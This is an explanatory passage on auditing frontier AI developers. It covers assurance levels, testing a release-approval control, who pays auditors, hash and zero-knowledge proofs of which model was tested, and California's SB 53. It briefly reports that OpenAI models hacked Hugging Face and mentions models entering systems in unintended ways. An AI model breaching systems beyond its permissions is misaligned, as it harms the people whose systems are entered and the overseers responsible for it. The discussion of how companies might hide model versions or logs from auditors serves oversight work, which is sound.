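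The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that enter systems in unintended ways. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends covering four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The accord clearly covers only the first two. Theft is a serious omission, because a thief who copies a model can run it without the company's safeguards.

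The accord also doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings, which go to the board committee. The EU's platform audits have many faults, but outsiders know about those faults because the platforms have to publish the reports. A customer who learns only that OpenAI or Google has "completed an independent assessment" will know less about the results than a job applicant in New York City, where employers must post a summary of the bias audits of their automated hiring tools.

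### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an auditor has taken on trust. At lower levels, the auditor relies more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines the whole organisation.

According to the January 2026 paper, AAL-1 matched the best practice in AI at the time and is a recommended starting point for frontier AI generally. An auditor at this level could disprove the company's claim by getting dangerous answers out of the model. If the model refused every time, the auditor could rule out an obvious failure in the version tested. But the company might have supplied a more cautious version than the one customers use.

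AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and considers risks across the company. With access to internal logs and staff, the auditor could probably find out if employees use a version without the safeguard, or if the company skipped its own tests before a release. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic look closer to this level, at least for the one question METR studied. But an auditor at AAL-2 would still have trouble ruling out that the company had hidden a whole set of logs.

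AAL-3 removes more of these assumptions, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out any materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet. They want governments, philanthropists and the companies to fund research and pilots.

AAL-4 is out of reach because the auditor would have to rule out a secret version of the model. That would require knowing what all of the company's chips were doing, including rented ones, without relying on the company's own records. If a company had 100,000 chips and the auditor could account for 99% of them, the remaining 1,000 would be more than enough to retrain an existing model to behave differently. The auditor would also need permission to inspect data centres owned by other firms.

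The accord doesn't specify an assurance level, so a company could meet it with an AAL-1 audit or something weaker. Brundage and colleagues also think that an audit finding should lapse automatically when one of its key assumptions stops being true, for example when the company changes the model. Without such a rule, a company could keep citing a favourable opinion after it had replaced the model.

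The proposal's nearly 50 authors include staff of METR, Transluce and AIUC, which all evaluate AI systems and so have a stake in it. The proposal acknowledges, however, that the best audits available today couldn't detect a determined liar.

### Following one control from policy to test

A common control at frontier companies requires staff to test each new model for dangerous capabilities and a committee to review the results. The committee can delay, change or stop the release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts the information auditors need into four kinds. The table applies them to this control.

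| Kind of information | Examples from Gomez and colleagues | What it could show about the release rule |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Governance frameworks, safety policies, organisation charts | Whether the committee has the authority to stop a release |
| Procedural | Internal reports, system documentation, control designs | Which test results are supposed to lead to a delay |
| Operational | Staff interviews, incident records, outputs of internal tests | What the committee knew and did before each release |
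| Technical | Model evaluations, logs, code, infrastructure | Whether the tests were sound, and whether anyone could release a model without approval |

An auditor could judge the design from the structural and procedural documents. To check whether the rule was followed, the auditor would take a list of releases from the systems that deploy the models, since the committee's minutes would omit any release that bypassed it. Each release should match an earlier decision, and that decision should match earlier test results.

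The list should include models that only employees use. The accord covers training as well as deployment, but Gomez and colleagues note that external assurance currently covers little of how companies use models internally before release.

The auditor should look for occasions when the committee stopped or changed a release, because even a complete set of approvals doesn't show that the committee affects releases.

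The auditor may have few release decisions to examine. Gomez and colleagues cite roughly one major release every 110 days, or about three a year. If a careful committee would step in on one release in four, it would still approve three in a row 42% of the time (0.75³), so a year without an intervention is only weak evidence that a committee isn't careful. If the auditor could examine 12 decisions, including smaller updates and internal uses, the chance that a careful committee never stepped in would drop to about 3%. The auditor would also need an independent view of how risky the models were, because the one-in-four rate is only an assumption.

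Suppose the auditor finds that the committee delayed a model by three weeks after poor results on a biology test. The company might have delayed it anyway, perhaps because it was short of chips. Messages from before the decision could show whether the launch had a firm date and whether other teams were ready. The auditor could then run the test on the version the committee rejected and the version the company released. If the rejected version gave 30 dangerous answers to 200 questions and the released version gave four, the auditor would have good evidence that the control changed the product. The auditor probably couldn't determine whether the control prevented an attack.

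The auditor should also look for warnings that never reached the committee. Duball reports that, according to emails seen by the New York Times, OpenAI staff had concerns about the cybersecurity of its models that went unheeded months before those models hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Committee minutes might not record such concerns, so confidential interviews with the people who ran the tests would be a better place to start. The auditor, not the company's managers, should choose whom to interview.

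Finally, the auditor could test the control directly. With the company's permission, the auditor would submit a harmless dummy model with failing scores to the release system and see whether the system blocked it. Submitting the model again without scores would show whether an engineer could skip the process.

Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance. They judge that governance audits are the cheapest and stay valid longest, while model audits need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly as people find new attacks. A company might therefore buy only the governance audit, but an auditor who ignored the tests could approve of a well-run committee that relies on worthless test results. Combining all three audits costs the most, though some of the evidence would serve more than one.

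### Who pays the auditor

The accord does not prevent a company from choosing and paying its own auditor. Companies normally do the same for financial audits, but large audit firms have thousands of clients and can afford to lose one. An auditor that specialised in the accord's signatories would have at most six clients, and losing one over an unfavourable report could force it to make staff redundant.

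Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Under that system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random,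 paid them from a central pool, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

A similar pool would be easy to set up for six companies. Each could contribute in proportion to its spending on computing, and an outside body could assign the auditors. The Frontier Model Forum would be a poor choice because its members are the companies being audited. The Gujarat results may not fully apply to AI audits, since a second inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions but might reasonably disagree with the first about a risk assessment. They should apply best to specific tests, such as whether a monitor received every logged action.

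Other funding arrangements also have problems. Donors can pay, as they do for METR, but they may lose interest, and a few could gain a lot of influence. Insurers that would have to pay for an accident have a good reason to want accurate audits, but they care mainly about the losses they cover. A government could appoint and pay the auditors, but an administration that regards AI leadership as a national priority might not want to hear that the country's leading AI companies are unsafe.

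Someone should check the auditors' work, whoever pays them. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This could do more to keep auditors independent than a declaration in their reports, because a lenient auditor would risk losing all its clients at once.

### Proving which model the auditor tested

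Even an honest and well-paid auditor needs to know that the model it tested is the one the company uses. Cryptography can partly solve this problem. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single number in the file produces a different string. A company could publish the hash of a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) without revealing the weights to the public. The auditor could then calculate the hash of the file it tested and check that it matches the published one.

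A matching hash shows that the auditor tested the file the company named, but not that customers' answers come from that file. To show this, the company could attach a zero-knowledge proof to an answer. Such a proof demonstrates that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, and here it would show that the answer came from the model with the published hash. Producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, so it isn't practical for everything a frontier model writes.

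A cheaper method is for the auditor to collect a random sample of answers that customers had received, rerun the same questions on the tested model with the same settings and random seed, and compare the results. If the company had sent 5% of requests to a different model, a sample of 59 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The customers should supply the answers, because a dishonest company could edit its own log. The comparison has to allow for small differences, since the same model can give slightly different results on different chips.

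Some chips can also sign a statement of which software they have loaded. An auditor who relies on this statement has to trust the chip's maker, and the leading maker, Nvidia, has signed the accord as an auditee.

All of these methods identify a model but don't show that it is safe. They can also miss changes outside the weights. If a company removed the filter that blocks dangerous answers, or gave the model new tools, the hash of the weights file would stay the same. A fuller proof would also have to cover the instructions, filters and permissions, which change more often than the weights.

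The proofs also depend on the cryptography behind them. At the December meeting, the task force and the companies repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, according to The Jerusalem Post. That view is more reassuring for an audit next month than for a record that investigators may need to rely on in ten years.

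### California's SB 53 and the state laws it inspired

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year before the accord. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

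SB 53 doesn't require outside verification of any of this. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and the summary for each model must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company whose evaluators did very little could comply by reporting that accurately. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

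SB 53 has since inspired laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to assess large developers and report on them every year. The office could provide a check that California's law lacks, because the companies neither choose it nor negotiate its terms. Its value will depend on whether it examines evidence from inside the companies or mostly reads what they publish.

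The accord and SB 53 would work better together than either does alone, because the accord provides the auditor that SB 53 lacks. SB 53 provides a legal duty, which the accord lacks, and a published framework that an auditor could use before the accord has standards at the end of January. An auditor hired on 31 December could pick out the promises in that framework that are specific enough to test, and check them against the past year's releases. The company, which already has to follow the framework, wrote those promises too, but it did so before it knew who would audit them, and in California it can face a penalty for breaking them.
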